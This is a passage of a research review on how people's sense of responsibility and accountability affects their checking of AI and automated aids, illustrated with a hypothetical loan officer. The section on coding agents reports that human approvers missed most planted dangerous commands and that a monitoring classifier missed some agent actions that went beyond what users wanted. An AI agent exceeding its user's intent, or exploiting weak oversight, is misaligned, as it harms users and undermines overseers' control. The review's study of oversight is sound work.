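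People may also have delegated to avoid the effort of choosing. In the real version, unlike the hypothetical one, people who kept the decision had to make it, so delegating spared them the choice as well as the responsibility. In both experiments, people delegated more when they found the decision hard. In the second, 41 per cent of those who found it very difficult delegated, compared with 16.8 per cent of those who found it very easy. Hard decisions take more effort and are also easier to regret, so this pattern doesn't show whether people were avoiding effort or regret.

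People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, by about three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale, and by a further quarter of a point if the delegate was an AI. But they had chosen to delegate, and people who never felt very responsible for the donation would have had less reason to make the decision themselves, so this doesn't prove that delegating reduced their sense of responsibility.

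### Why people might prefer a human adviser

When the machine only advises, a wish to share responsibility seems to have the opposite effect, drawing people towards human advisers. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023), 806 people chose between a human adviser and an algorithm for medical or financial decisions. They saw the human as more responsible, which made them more likely to prefer the human. Making it harder to offload responsibility onto an adviser changed how responsible people thought the human was, but not the algorithm.

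These results can be reconciled with those of Hüholt and Szech. Someone who takes advice still has to decide, and may want an adviser who can share the responsibility if things go wrong, which a doctor can do more convincingly than a program. Someone who delegates can hand over the whole decision, so it matters less whether the delegate can be responsible. People's reasons for delegating in the donation experiment fit this explanation quite well. Of the few who delegated to another person, nearly half wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with about a fifth of those who delegated to the AI.

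*Hiding Behind Machines* discusses blame avoidance, a separate motive in which people delegate because they expect milder punishment from others, however responsible they feel. A manager could feel fully responsible for a layoff and still let an algorithm choose who loses their job, so that colleagues would be angry at the algorithm. The donation experiments largely exclude this motive, since no third party was there to punish anyone.

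They also exclude personal gain, because participants' pay did not depend on the choice. Other experiments include it. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2019 study by Kirchkamp and Strobel in which people behaved more selfishly when they shared a decision with a machine, much as they did when they shared it with another person. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the two kinds of team. Hüholt and Szech also cite a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues in which people left a machine's decision uncorrected when it benefited them. In such cases, people may use the machine as an excuse for something they already wanted to do.

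The best direct evidence that people want relief from responsibility comes from interviews by Freisinger and Schneider (2024), who asked people to imagine deciding whom to lay off. Those who delegated to an AI said they mainly wanted to lighten the burden of responsibility. But people don't always know their own motives, and these participants bore no real responsibility because the layoffs were imaginary.

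Most operators can't choose the AI's role as these participants could. Marta's bank decides whether the model advises her or replaces her, and she may still feel responsible for decisions she never wanted to give up. If the bank let its officers choose which files to hand over, they would probably hand over the hardest ones. The model would then decide the cases that most needed careful judgement, and the officers might feel least responsible for them.

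## Whether the AI's role changes how closely people check

An operator can feel less responsible and still check just as carefully, so checking has to be measured separately from felt responsibility. The most useful experiments keep the task the same and vary how much of it the machine does. Most used older automation, and in nearly all of them a person still made the final decision.

### Giving the machine more of the decision

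Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave airline pilots different versions of a tool for rerouting a flight around bad weather. In the least automated version, pilots sketched routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In the most automated version, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem. When that route was poor, pilots using this version explored fewer alternatives and accepted it more often.

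The pilots chose the route in every version, so the timing of the proposal may explain this result more than who decided. Similarly, Marta has to think about a loan file before seeing the model's answer only if the bank has the model review her decisions.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested an aid for pilots dealing with icing in a flight simulator. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail require different responses. Nine pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was, nine had a command display, which showed what to do, and nine had no aid. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the display was right and worse when it was wrong. Wrong commands reduced performance more than wrong status information. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) did not find this difference between displays in a study of 30 instructor pilots. Pilots in that study did have fewer stalls if they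 could see the aid's confidence change from moment to moment, perhaps because they could tell when a check was worth making.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people choose which unit should engage which target in a simulated battlefield task. One aid only organised the information, while three others recommended pairings. Mistaken recommendations reduced accuracy more than mistaken information did when the aids were right 80 per cent of the time. When the aids were right only 60 per cent of the time, both kinds of mistake reduced accuracy.

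Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2008) made the comparison closest to a change from advisor to decider, using the same simulated life-support system as Bahner's team. One version of their aid named the fault, another also recommended a repair, and a third carried out the repair once the operator approved it. About 43 per cent of participants missed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, whichever version they used.

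People seem to cope worse with a machine's mistakes once it gives them an answer they would otherwise have had to work out. Letting the machine also act on that answer, subject to approval, made no visible difference. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and found that the drawbacks of automation grew mainly when it moved from analysing information to selecting actions. The 2008 result doesn't fit that boundary perfectly, because people missed just as many errors when the aid only named the fault. But naming the fault was the hard part of the task, and every version of the aid did it.

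If this is right, whether Marta's screen shows "refuse" or "the payslip and the bank statement disagree" may matter more than whether she signs as decision-maker or approver. Both views can explain why. Once an answer is on the screen, Marta may feel that the model has taken over the job, as the diffusion view suggests, or she may see less point in working out the answer again, as the payoff view suggests.

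People can also change a machine's role without changing its software. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft and colleagues (2023) had people look for aircraft on conflicting paths with the help of aids of varying reliability. They used a computational model to estimate how far each person treated the aid as an adviser and how far its output simply triggered a response. People with an aid were more accurate than people without one when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong.

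### Searching just as long and finding less

If people check less closely when working with a machine because they feel less responsible, those who miss more errors with a machine should also report feeling less responsible. Cymek and colleagues measured both missed errors and felt responsibility in their experiment with circuit boards.

Students looked for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, which let the software record how much of each board a student uncovered and for how long. One group received boards that a robot arm called Panda had apparently inspected, with red marks around the defects. The other group worked alone while Panda appeared to inspect different boards, so both groups had a robot nearby. Panda inspected nothing, and the experimenters had placed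 the marks. The marks were perfect in the first three blocks of 80 boards each, but in the fourth block, five of the 24 defects had no mark.

The final sample was 42 students. Both groups uncovered roughly nine-tenths of each board and took about the same time, starting at 19 seconds per image and speeding up to about 11. Students in both groups said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task, with no significant differences in their ratings. But those who worked after the robot found an average of 3.30 of the five unmarked defects, a miss rate of 34 per cent, while those who worked alone found 4.23 of the same five, a miss rate of 15 per cent.

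The students missed more errors without any detectable change in felt responsibility or visible effort, which is a problem for the simple responsibility account. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students kept moving the mouse but took in less of what they uncovered, as Manzey's team had described when they wrote of looking but not seeing. The loss was easier to see in a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey, where people who double-checked the work of a nearly perfect human colleague checked less and less often.

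Lower attention could explain the result, but so could less practice and a lower expectation of finding defects. By the fourth block, a typical student working alone had found nearly 60 defects. A student working after the robot had seen 240 boards without a single unmarked defect, so they had no practice at finding one and little reason to expect one. That alone could make people worse at spotting defects, even if they felt fully responsible. Testing a group working alone on boards with very few defects would help to separate the two explanations.

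The evidence on felt responsibility is also weak, because it comes from one statement, "I felt responsible for the task", which students rated once after about 90 minutes of work. Someone could agree with it and still have assumed that the robot had dealt with the scratches. Agreement was high in both groups, leaving little room for a difference. The means and the exclusions imply groups of 22 and 20. With so few people, a difference in ratings would have to be nearly 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of being significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate fall in felt responsibility.

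The evidence for the main result is also weaker than it looks. The published p-value of .029 seems to come from a one-sided test. That is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but a two-sided test would give about .07. They left the fourth block out of their tests of search time and area, even though it was the block with the unmarked defects. The average search times they plotted for that block were similar in the two groups.

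### Crediting the AI and following its mistakes

A larger experiment did find a link between responsibility and errors. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants made a first judgement, saw a machine-learning model's recommendation and could then change their minds. About half also saw an explanation of how each feature of the car affected the model's estimate. The experimenters altered some of the model's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

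On average, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about once in the 12 tasks, and 53 per cent never did. People who gave the AI more of the responsibility for the outcome made this mistake more often (standardised coefficient .33, compared with .27 for trust in the AI's competence). The analysis included both factors and so separated them, which Skitka's flight simulator study had not done.

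Matschak and colleagues argue that people who assign responsibility to an AI have less reason to examine its advice. As in Skitka's study, the causation could also run the other way, because participants rated responsibility after finishing the task. Those who had repeatedly switched to the AI's answers would have had good reason to agree that it "should get credit for most of what was accomplished".

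If switching caused the ratings, people who followed the AI's correct advice should also have given it more responsibility. In the full model, that association was not significant, which seems to favour the researchers' interpretation. But the simple correlations are closer, at .32 for following wrong advice and .19 for following correct advice. With 200 people, the .19 correlation is also unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two correlations could be.

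Only access to the explanations was randomly assigned, and it had little effect on responsibility or errors. Seeing the explanations correlated at .10 with assigning responsibility to the AI and at .11 with following its wrong advice, and neither correlation was distinguishable from zero. The experiment therefore didn't substantially change how responsible people felt, so it didn't test how such a change affects their decisions. It also measured whether people changed their answers, not what evidence they looked at. The AI acted only as an adviser throughout.

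### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Coding agents provide much more data on people who move between roles. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. Users could turn off these requests, let the agent work and interrupt it when they wanted to. This change is like Marta's move from approval to veto.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are watching for moments when they need to step in, and haven't necessarily given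 up oversight.

That may be true, but interruptions would probably rise even if users paid no more attention. Users who approve each command can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once approval is automatic, they have to interrupt. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching errors. About 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user had enough help to continue alone. Users also chose their own settings rather than being assigned to a role, and people who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who stop after ten.

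Programmers also do much of their checking outside approvals and interruptions. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the code afterwards. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 40.2 per cent let agents run with little active monitoring. One interviewee said that following an agent too closely could defeat the purpose of using one.

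Users can behave very differently within a single role. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, although they are the approvers in both cases. A plan comes up less often than a command and affects much more work, so reading it is more likely to be worth the effort. Still, users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, rather than because they found a mistake.

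An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that people aren't checking, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a test with planted errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier reviews commands in place of the user. Its published totals imply the following:

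| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. If the testers had also reviewed, in the same way, the commands that auto mode allowed, the combined rate would have been 89.6 per cent. The human approver would have added only 0.6 percentage points, which is close to nothing, as with the second crew member in Skitka's simulator.

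Testers also did worse as the session went on, rejecting about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Reichenbach's students, by contrast, checked about as thoroughly after a long run of correct diagnoses as at the start. Dozens of quick requests may make people click through out of habit sooner than a few fault diagnoses do. The decline could also look larger than it was if the testers who clicked through requests fastest were more likely to reach 50.

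The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer with a real database, so 13.6 per cent may be too low for ordinary work. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its own product. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes people's inattention to "approval fatigue", but also reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. It acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

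The test shows that people can check very badly as approvers. Every tester had that role, so the test doesn't show whether people would check better as decision-makers or worse with a veto.

Weak checking may be a cause of the AI's role as well as a result of it. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off. Programmers who see little point in approving commands can switch the requests off, which makes the agent the sole decider. Usage data could therefore show a link between the decider role and low checking even if the role had no effect on attention.

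Staying busy doesn't guarantee effective checking either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing coding agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. The students with the circuit boards also missed errors while checking, but the reason seems to be different. They uncovered the right parts of the board and overlooked the defects, while the programmers often looked in the wrong place.

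### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies tests the role label directly by giving two groups the same current AI model and telling one group that it advises and the other that it decides. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues can't show whether the label changes how well people catch errors, because its assistant made none.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) offers people the same AI advisers in different roles. Participants can consult an adviser, let it draft a message for them to review, or let it act for them. The study examines which adviser people choose for each role and whether they want one at all, but it does not examine how closely they check the adviser afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites a comparison by Chen and colleagues (2026) of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer. That comparison may be more directly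 relevant to approval and veto.

A controlled test would need at least three groups of loan officers, assigned to advice, approval or veto, all with the same files, model, planted errors and time limit. The advice and approval groups would see the same information and click once per file, so only the description of their role would differ. If the approvers opened fewer documents and also felt less responsible, that would be good evidence for the diffusion view. The payoff view predicts no difference between these two groups, because the description doesn't change the error rate or the effort a check takes. Comparing approval with veto would show the effect of letting officers finish their files without doing anything.

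The experimenters would have to ask about felt responsibility before the officers learned how many errors they had missed. Even then, a link between responsibility and checking wouldn't prove that one caused the other. Another group could see a message such as "Final decision authority remains with you", which Matschak and colleagues proposed as a safeguard but did not test.

Anthropic's change to Claude Code allows a rougher comparison. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans started in auto mode by default, so many users stopped approving individual commands at about the same time. Researchers with access to the records could compare how carefully those users reviewed finished code before and after the change. But the change also gave users the classifier, so those who reviewed less might have been responding to a safer agent rather than to the AI's new role.

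## Whether making people accountable makes them check

If people check a machine less because they feel less responsible, an employer should be able to get them to check more by making them justify their decisions. Experimenters have tested this since the 1990s, with mixed results.

### What people have to justify

The best evidence that accountability works comes from older automation. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 181 non-pilots fly simulated flights with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. They told one group that nobody was recording anything. They told each of the other four groups that they would have to justify how well they had met a different goal: overall performance, accuracy, speed or tracking (keeping the aircraft on target with a joystick).

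People held accountable for overall performance or accuracy checked the aid more and made fewer omission and commission errors. Those held accountable for speed or tracking checked it least and made no fewer errors.

What people are accountable for therefore matters. Suppose Marta's manager meets her every month to discuss how many loan files she has closed per hour. She is accountable for her speed, which gives her a reason to check less.

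Parasuraman and Manzey objected in their 2010 review that goal-setting could explain these results without accountability. People who are told they must justify their accuracy also learn that accuracy is the goal. Participants might have moved their attention from the joystick to the gauges even if they had not expected any questions afterwards. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would have needed a group that was told to aim for accuracy but did not have to justify it.

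The crew study counts slightly against this objection. Some students were told to verify the aid's directives but were not told they would have to justify themselves, and they made as many errors as the others. But an instruction to verify is narrower than a goal of being accurate, so this is only weak evidence that accountability adds something.

The comparison group may also make accountability look more powerful than it would be at work. People in experiments usually expect someone to evaluate them, which makes it hard to create a group that feels unaccountable. Telling people that nobody is recording anything avoids this problem, but it makes them less accountable than almost any employee. Marta's bank already keeps her signature with every file, so one more review would probably change her behaviour less than accountability changes behaviour in these experiments.

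### Pilots who already felt accountable

Two years earlier, the same research group had tested accountability on airline pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998, *Automation Bias*). Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers then grouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation had double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

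This pattern can't show that feeling accountable causes checking. A conscientious pilot may feel accountable and also double-check, without either causing the other. A pilot who has just double-checked also has good reason to report feeling accountable. Random assignment would rule out both possibilities, but the researchers found no effect in the part of the experiment that used it. They also looked for the pattern only after their planned comparison had failed, and if pilots are sorted into groups in enough different ways, some of those groups may well differ by chance.

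The failed manipulation doesn't prove that accountability is useless for professionals. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and to a regulator, so an experimenter's questions may add very little. The students and other lay people in the simulator had no such existing accountability, so there was more room for the questions to change their behavior.

A much larger set of experiments on current AI has a similar weakness. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) ran six experiments with 1,370 people, who imagined themselves in service jobs reviewing the work of a generative AI. In one, they approved or rejected four social media posts for a clothing shop. Two of the posts contradicted the client's brief. One claimed that the shop was open around the clock, and the other promised free shipping on every order. The researchers told half of the participants to verify everything,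 send it to a manager and justify their decisions, and told the other half that basic verification was enough and that the posts could go out without a manager's review.

Le and Kunz conclude that a lack of accountability is the main driver of complacency. But they based their main analysis on how accountable participants said they felt, not on their randomly assigned groups. People who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, and those with higher scores accepted the false posts more often. Apart from this indirect link, felt accountability had no significant association with accepting the posts.

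The indirect link was also small. The odds of accepting the post about opening hours were about 17 per cent higher for each point less of felt accountability on a seven-point scale. The instructions raised felt accountability only from 5.63 to 6.07. If the link is causal, that would have lowered the odds by about 7 per cent.

Another of the experiments suggests that accountability matters most when people are busy. Participants processed a customer's refund using an AI report that failed to mention that a charger was missing. Low accountability was most clearly associated with complacency when participants had read a long, detailed procedure and also imagined having several other urgent tasks. In the other three combinations of complexity and workload, the association was too weak to distinguish from zero. Accountability may keep people checking when other tasks compete for their attention,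 but participants only imagined the heavy workload, which is much easier than having one.

### An unreliable aid and a legal notice

Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task. They were helped by an automated aid, again not current AI, that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

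The payoff view can explain this, because checking is most worthwhile when the machine is often wrong. But even the better aid was wrong one time in five, and few banks would use a model with that error rate. The experiment can't show whether accountability would help with a machine that is nearly always right, where the payoff view predicts it would do little. If the students were evenly divided, only about 26 were accountable, so the experiment could also have missed a real difference between the two aids.

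In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested the kind of notice an employer might use. They analysed the choices of 93 people, 90 per cent of them full-time students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard they believed an AI had produced. The experimenters had deliberately made the dashboard rate two applicants per job too highly and one too low, the latter because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

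One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that verifying the ratings was essential. The responsibility group read that the GDPR, the European data protection law, required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
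|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.43 | 14.76 | 9.91 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The responsibility notice did not significantly change checking or the quality of the choices. The error warning increased some kinds of checking, though only four of 18 comparisons with the basic group were significant, and did not improve the choices. Under the payoff rule, the warning raises people's estimate of the error rate, while the notice raises the share of the loss they feel as their own. The results are consistent with the error rate mattering more, but Kupfer and colleagues compared each group only with the basic group, so they did not show that the warning worked better than the notice.

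With about 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a useful effect. For the first job, people who read the responsibility notice opened 2.15 more detailed pages than the basic group. The confidence interval runs from 3.90 fewer pages to 8.20 more, so the notice might have worked as well as the warning, which added 6.86. Even without a notice, participants chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, which left little room for improvement.

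It is not clear that the notice made people feel more responsible, either. Kupfer and colleagues checked this by asking whether participants had reviewed the dashboard's ratings because they felt responsible for the selection "due to the GDPR". Agreement averaged 3.50 out of 5 in the responsibility group and 2.64 in the basic group. But the experimenters had not mentioned the GDPR to the basic group, so its members could have felt just as responsible for other reasons and still disagreed.

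*The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) evidently reports a second analysis of the same experiment, because the sample, tasks and dashboard match, so it does not count as another failed test. The researchers also tested something different here. They found that people who spread their attention evenly over the applicants chose better, and that the responsibility notice did not change the strength of this relationship.

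Their analysis is clearer about the people who didn't check. In 31 of the 186 selections, the participant opened no applicant's page, and all 31 selections contained errors. Thirteen people opened no pages for either job.

| Study | Participants | What the experimenters changed | Checking | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues, 1998 | Airline pilots | Accountability for performance | No significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable checked more | No significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable made fewer |
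| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000 | 181 non-pilots | Having to justify one of four goals, or no recording | More for overall performance or accuracy, least for speed or tracking | Fewer for overall performance or accuracy only |
| Shah and Bliss, 2017 | 52 students | Accountability, and an aid right 60% or 80% of the time | – | The worse aid caused extra errors only without accountability |
| Kupfer and colleagues, 2023, and Malin and colleagues, 2024 | 93 people, mostly students | GDPR notice and announced questions about reasoning | No significant effect | No significant effect |
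| Le and Kunz, 2026 | 1,370 people in six experiments | Full verification with a manager's review, or a basic check | People who felt less accountable were more complacent | Only an indirect link with felt accountability |

### Who is asking, when and about what

In a 1999 review of research on accountability, mostly without machines, Lerner and Tetlock asked when it makes people think more carefully. They concluded that it does so mainly under these conditions:

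- **People learn about it before they decide.** Someone who has already decided tends to look for arguments in favour of that decision.
- **They don't know the audience's views.** Someone who knows what the audience wants to hear can simply say it.
- **The audience will judge how they decided, not how things turned out.** Someone who must answer for a result may defend a bad decision instead of reconsidering it.

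They added that the audience should care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed and have a legitimate reason to ask.

These conditions don't explain the mixed results very well. Participants in the recruitment experiment knew before they started that they would have to answer questions, so timing can't explain why the notice failed. The audience's views don't explain it either, because the notice told participants they had to verify the ratings, and those who wanted to please the experimenters should have opened more pages.

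Kupfer et al. and Malin et al. both suggest that the notice failed because it made people responsible for the outcome rather than the process. But the notice also told people they would be asked about their reasoning, which is accountability for the process. And in the flight simulator, accountability for accuracy worked, even though accuracy is closer to an outcome than a process.

Differences in the tasks may explain more. The simulator's tracking task constantly competed with the gauges for attention, so accountability for accuracy could draw attention back to the gauges. Recruiters had up to ten minutes for each job and nothing else to do, so those willing to open the pages already could. The comparison groups also differed, since the non-pilots who thought nobody was recording anything had less reason to try than an ordinary participant. No experiment has varied these features one at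 a time, so this explanation is tentative.

A further experiment by Le and Kunz seems to contradict Lerner and Tetlock's third condition. Participants reviewed an AI-written letter that wrongly blamed a customer's home power supply for a faulty television. Some imagined that their employer would judge them on whether they followed its review procedures, and others imagined being judged on results such as customer satisfaction. More complacent participants were more inclined to accept the letter when the employer judged procedure, but not when it judged results.

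The contradiction is partly one of wording. Lerner and Tetlock were writing about people who have to explain how they reached a judgement, while these participants had to follow set steps whatever the result. If Marta's bank asked whether she had opened every document, she could satisfy it by clicking through them without reading. If it asked why she believed the payslip, she would have to have read it. For a person of average complacency, the tendency to accept the letter also did not differ significantly between the two kinds of accountability, so the experiment does not show that judging people by their results reduces errors overall.

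Expecting to be questioned may change people's behavior even when the questioner isn't in the room. Wilkins kept authority figures out of the hospital experiment, and students who expected an interview still behaved differently. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to be the published version, reports that these students also took more time. Neither version measured checking. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long such effects last, because the experiments are short. An officer who has justified hundreds of decisions may learn which answers satisfy the reviewer and stop thinking about the files.

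The 2018 experiment on redundant monitoring found that individual feedback also matters when people share the monitoring. But expecting an evaluation is not always enough. Anthropic's testers expected one and still approved most of the dangerous commands, perhaps because they did not know what the evaluation was about and had no particular reason to concentrate on catching errors.

### When following the machine is easier to defend

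Accountability can also make decisions worse, because people who expect to explain a decision may choose the option that is easiest to justify. If Marta thinks her manager trusts the model, "I followed the approved model" will seem like a safer answer than "I disagreed with it". Following a machine for this reason is called defensive reliance.

Suppose, using invented numbers, Marta expects 3 units of blame if she follows the model and it is wrong, and 10 if she overrules it and it is right. She reads a file and becomes 70 per cent sure that the model was wrong to refuse the loan. Following the model gives her an expected blame of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and overruling it gives 0.3 × 10 = 3, so she refuses a loan she thinks the bank should probably grant. She will overrule the model only when she is more than 10/13, or about 77 per cent, sure that it is wrong. If nobody were going to ask, or if both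 mistakes brought equal blame, she would overrule it whenever she was more than 50 per cent sure.

This also gives Marta less reason to check. A document that would make her 70 per cent sure is no use to her, because she would follow the model anyway. She may still open it to show that she was careful, so a log could record more checking even though she corrects fewer errors. This argument only requires Marta to expect that following the AI will reduce blame, whether or not it does.

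Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla apply similar reasoning to managers in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. They note that accountability usually leads to more effort and better decisions, but that anticipating a third party's preferences can lead to worse ones. Managers face more accountability in reporting decisions than in operating decisions, and in reporting decisions they may expect that the people they answer to will value an algorithm's advice.

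Defensive reliance is an example of the problem Lerner and Tetlock warned about, in which people answer to an audience whose views they already know. Wilkins points out that such audiences are common at work, because employees usually know who their managers are. Knowing the audience's views can also make people rely on a model too little. An accountable officer who knows that the bank's auditors distrust the model might overrule it when it is right.

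None of the experiments in the table measured whether people followed a machine because they thought doing so would be easier to defend. That motive is plausible, though, and some workplaces seem to encourage it. The recruiting director interviewed by Lee and colleagues had to explain herself to the team only when she disagreed with the system. A bank could avoid this by asking officers to justify a random sample of their decisions, including those in which they agreed with the model, so that agreeing would no longer be a way to avoid questions.

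### Paying people to decide for themselves

An employer can also change the payoff directly, without asking anyone to justify anything. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

Here $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ are the chances that the AI and the person are right, $\lambda$ is the effort of working out an answer, $\gamma$ is the reward for a correct decision, and $\beta$ is the penalty for a wrong one. The last term means that people should sometimes accept the AI's answer even when their own is more likely to be right.

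Suppose Marta would be right on 90 per cent of files and the model is right on 85 per cent. A correct decision is worth 10 to her, a wrong one −10, and the effort of working through a file −2. The threshold is 0.90 − 2/20 = 0.80. The model's accuracy is above it, so she accepts its answers even though her own would be right more often.

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, $\theta$, for each correct answer that the person works out independently. The rule becomes

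$$P_{AI} \ge P_H + \frac{\theta P_H - \lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

A bonus of $\lambda / P_H$, about 2.2 in Marta's case, exactly offsets her effort, so she decides for herself whenever she is better than the model. A bonus of 5 would be too large, because it would raise the threshold to 1.025 and she would work through every file even if the model were perfect.

They tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted that answer or chose one themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus a flat bonus of 3p if they had chosen the answer themselves. The third earned 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p for choosing correctly themselves, only when the AI's confidence was low. All three groups could earn the same maximum. The last row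 of the table is approximate because it is the published accuracy multiplied by the number of images.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without choosing one | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose an answer themselves, but the same one as the AI's | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images classified | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
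| Correct answers | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people simply accepted the AI's answer. Part of the drop came from participants who admitted choosing to "solve" images on which they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus. Marta could do the same by clicking "decide myself" and entering the model's answer.

People with the targeted bonus also accepted the AI's answer less often on images where the AI was better than people, 52 per cent of the time compared with 73 per cent without a bonus. But they were more accurate on those images, at 87 per cent compared with 81.

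Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved accuracy and the flat one reduced it, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it appears from their statistics. They report a gain of 0.09 standard deviations from the targeted bonus, with a t-statistic of 5.04. With 60 people in each group, that gain would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, far from significant. Even their largest gain, from 50 to 57 per cent on images where people were better than the AI, would probably not be significant in an ordinary test. The fall in acceptance, however, is large enough to be convincing under any reasonable test.

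The targeted bonus also slowed people down. In five minutes, they gave about one fewer correct answer than people with no bonus, because they were slightly more accurate but got through fewer images. The value of such a bonus to a bank therefore depends on whether Marta has a fixed number of files to finish or a queue that keeps growing.

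## Whom people blame when a person and an AI fail together

When Marta lets through a bad loan that the model also missed, customers, managers and perhaps a jury decide how much to blame her. Experiments can test whether outsiders blame her heavily even when she had little control, as the crumple-zone view predicts, or blame her less as the model takes over more of the decision.

How much people blame a person who fails together with an AI depends partly on the comparison. That person might get less blame than someone who works alone, but more than someone with a human partner.

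### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described cars with two drivers, each of which could be a person or a machine. The main driver steered, and the second monitored the first and could override it. When a machine steers and a person monitors, as with Tesla's Autopilot, the person has something like Marta's veto.

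Every crash killed a pedestrian. In one version, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian, so only the second driver made a mistake. In the other, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing, so both made a mistake. Americans recruited online in 2017 rated, from 0 to 100, how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The two sets of ratings were similar, so the researchers combined them.

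When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether it was a person or a machine. In the first study, 786 participants rated blame at 84 for a machine that wrongly overrode a person and 19 for the person. When a person wrongly overrode a machine, they rated blame at 87 for the person and 16 for the machine.

The results differed when everyone in control made a mistake. The second study had 779 participants and added cars with a single driver. Its figures for the machine combine ratings of the car and of its manufacturer.

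| Who steered and who monitored | Person, first study | Person, second study | Machine, first study | Machine, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | 76 | – | 36 |
| Person, monitored by a person | 74 and 74 | – | – | – |
| Person, monitored by a machine | 78 | 73 | 53 | 49 |
| Machine, monitored by a person | 73 | 70 | 57 | 60 |
| Machine, monitored by a machine | – | – | 68 and 69 | – |
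| Machine alone | – | 33 | – | 76 |

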